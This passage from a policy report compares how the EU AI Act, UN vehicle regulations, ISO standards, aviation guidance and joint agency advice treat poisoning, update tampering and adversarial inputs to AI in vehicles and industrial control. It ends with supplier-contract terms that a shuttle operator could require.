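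The second set, from December 2025, covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. US and Australian agencies led the work with partners from several other countries. They advise operators to understand the risks before adding AI, test it, keep people in charge and plan for it to fail safely. This advice is most useful against runtime threats.

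### The duties compared

| Instrument | Training duty | Update duty | Observation duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Guard against data and model poisoning | General duty to resist outside tampering | Guard against adversarial examples | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; indirect for vehicles and aircraft |
| UN Regulation 155 | None by name; general and supplier risks | Secure updates, keys and settings | Assess spoofing and sensor interference | Condition of approval where it applies |
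| UN Regulation 156 | None by name | Secure, record and validate each update | None | Condition of approval where it applies |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Through general risk analysis | Through general risk analysis | Through general risk analysis | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence on data and development | Safety over the component's life | Safe behaviour despite faults and limitations | Voluntary |
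| EASA guidance, 2024 | Manage data and its security risks | Frozen models only | Identify security risks to the system | Guidance |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | No specific duty | Treats fixed and changing systems separately | No specific duty | Plan only |
| Joint data guidance, 2025 | Track, sign and check data | Detect changes to data | Protect operating data | Advice |
| Joint operational technology guidance, 2025 | Assess AI risks before use | Test and oversee the system | Human oversight and safe failure | Advice |

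A shuttle operator can use its supplier contract to cover what the update rules omit, without waiting for the law to change. The contract could require the supplier to send a signed list of training recordings, simulator settings and software libraries with every new policy. It could also require tests with false gap readings and a monitor that uses a separate sensor. The contract should give the operator the right to inspect the underlying records.
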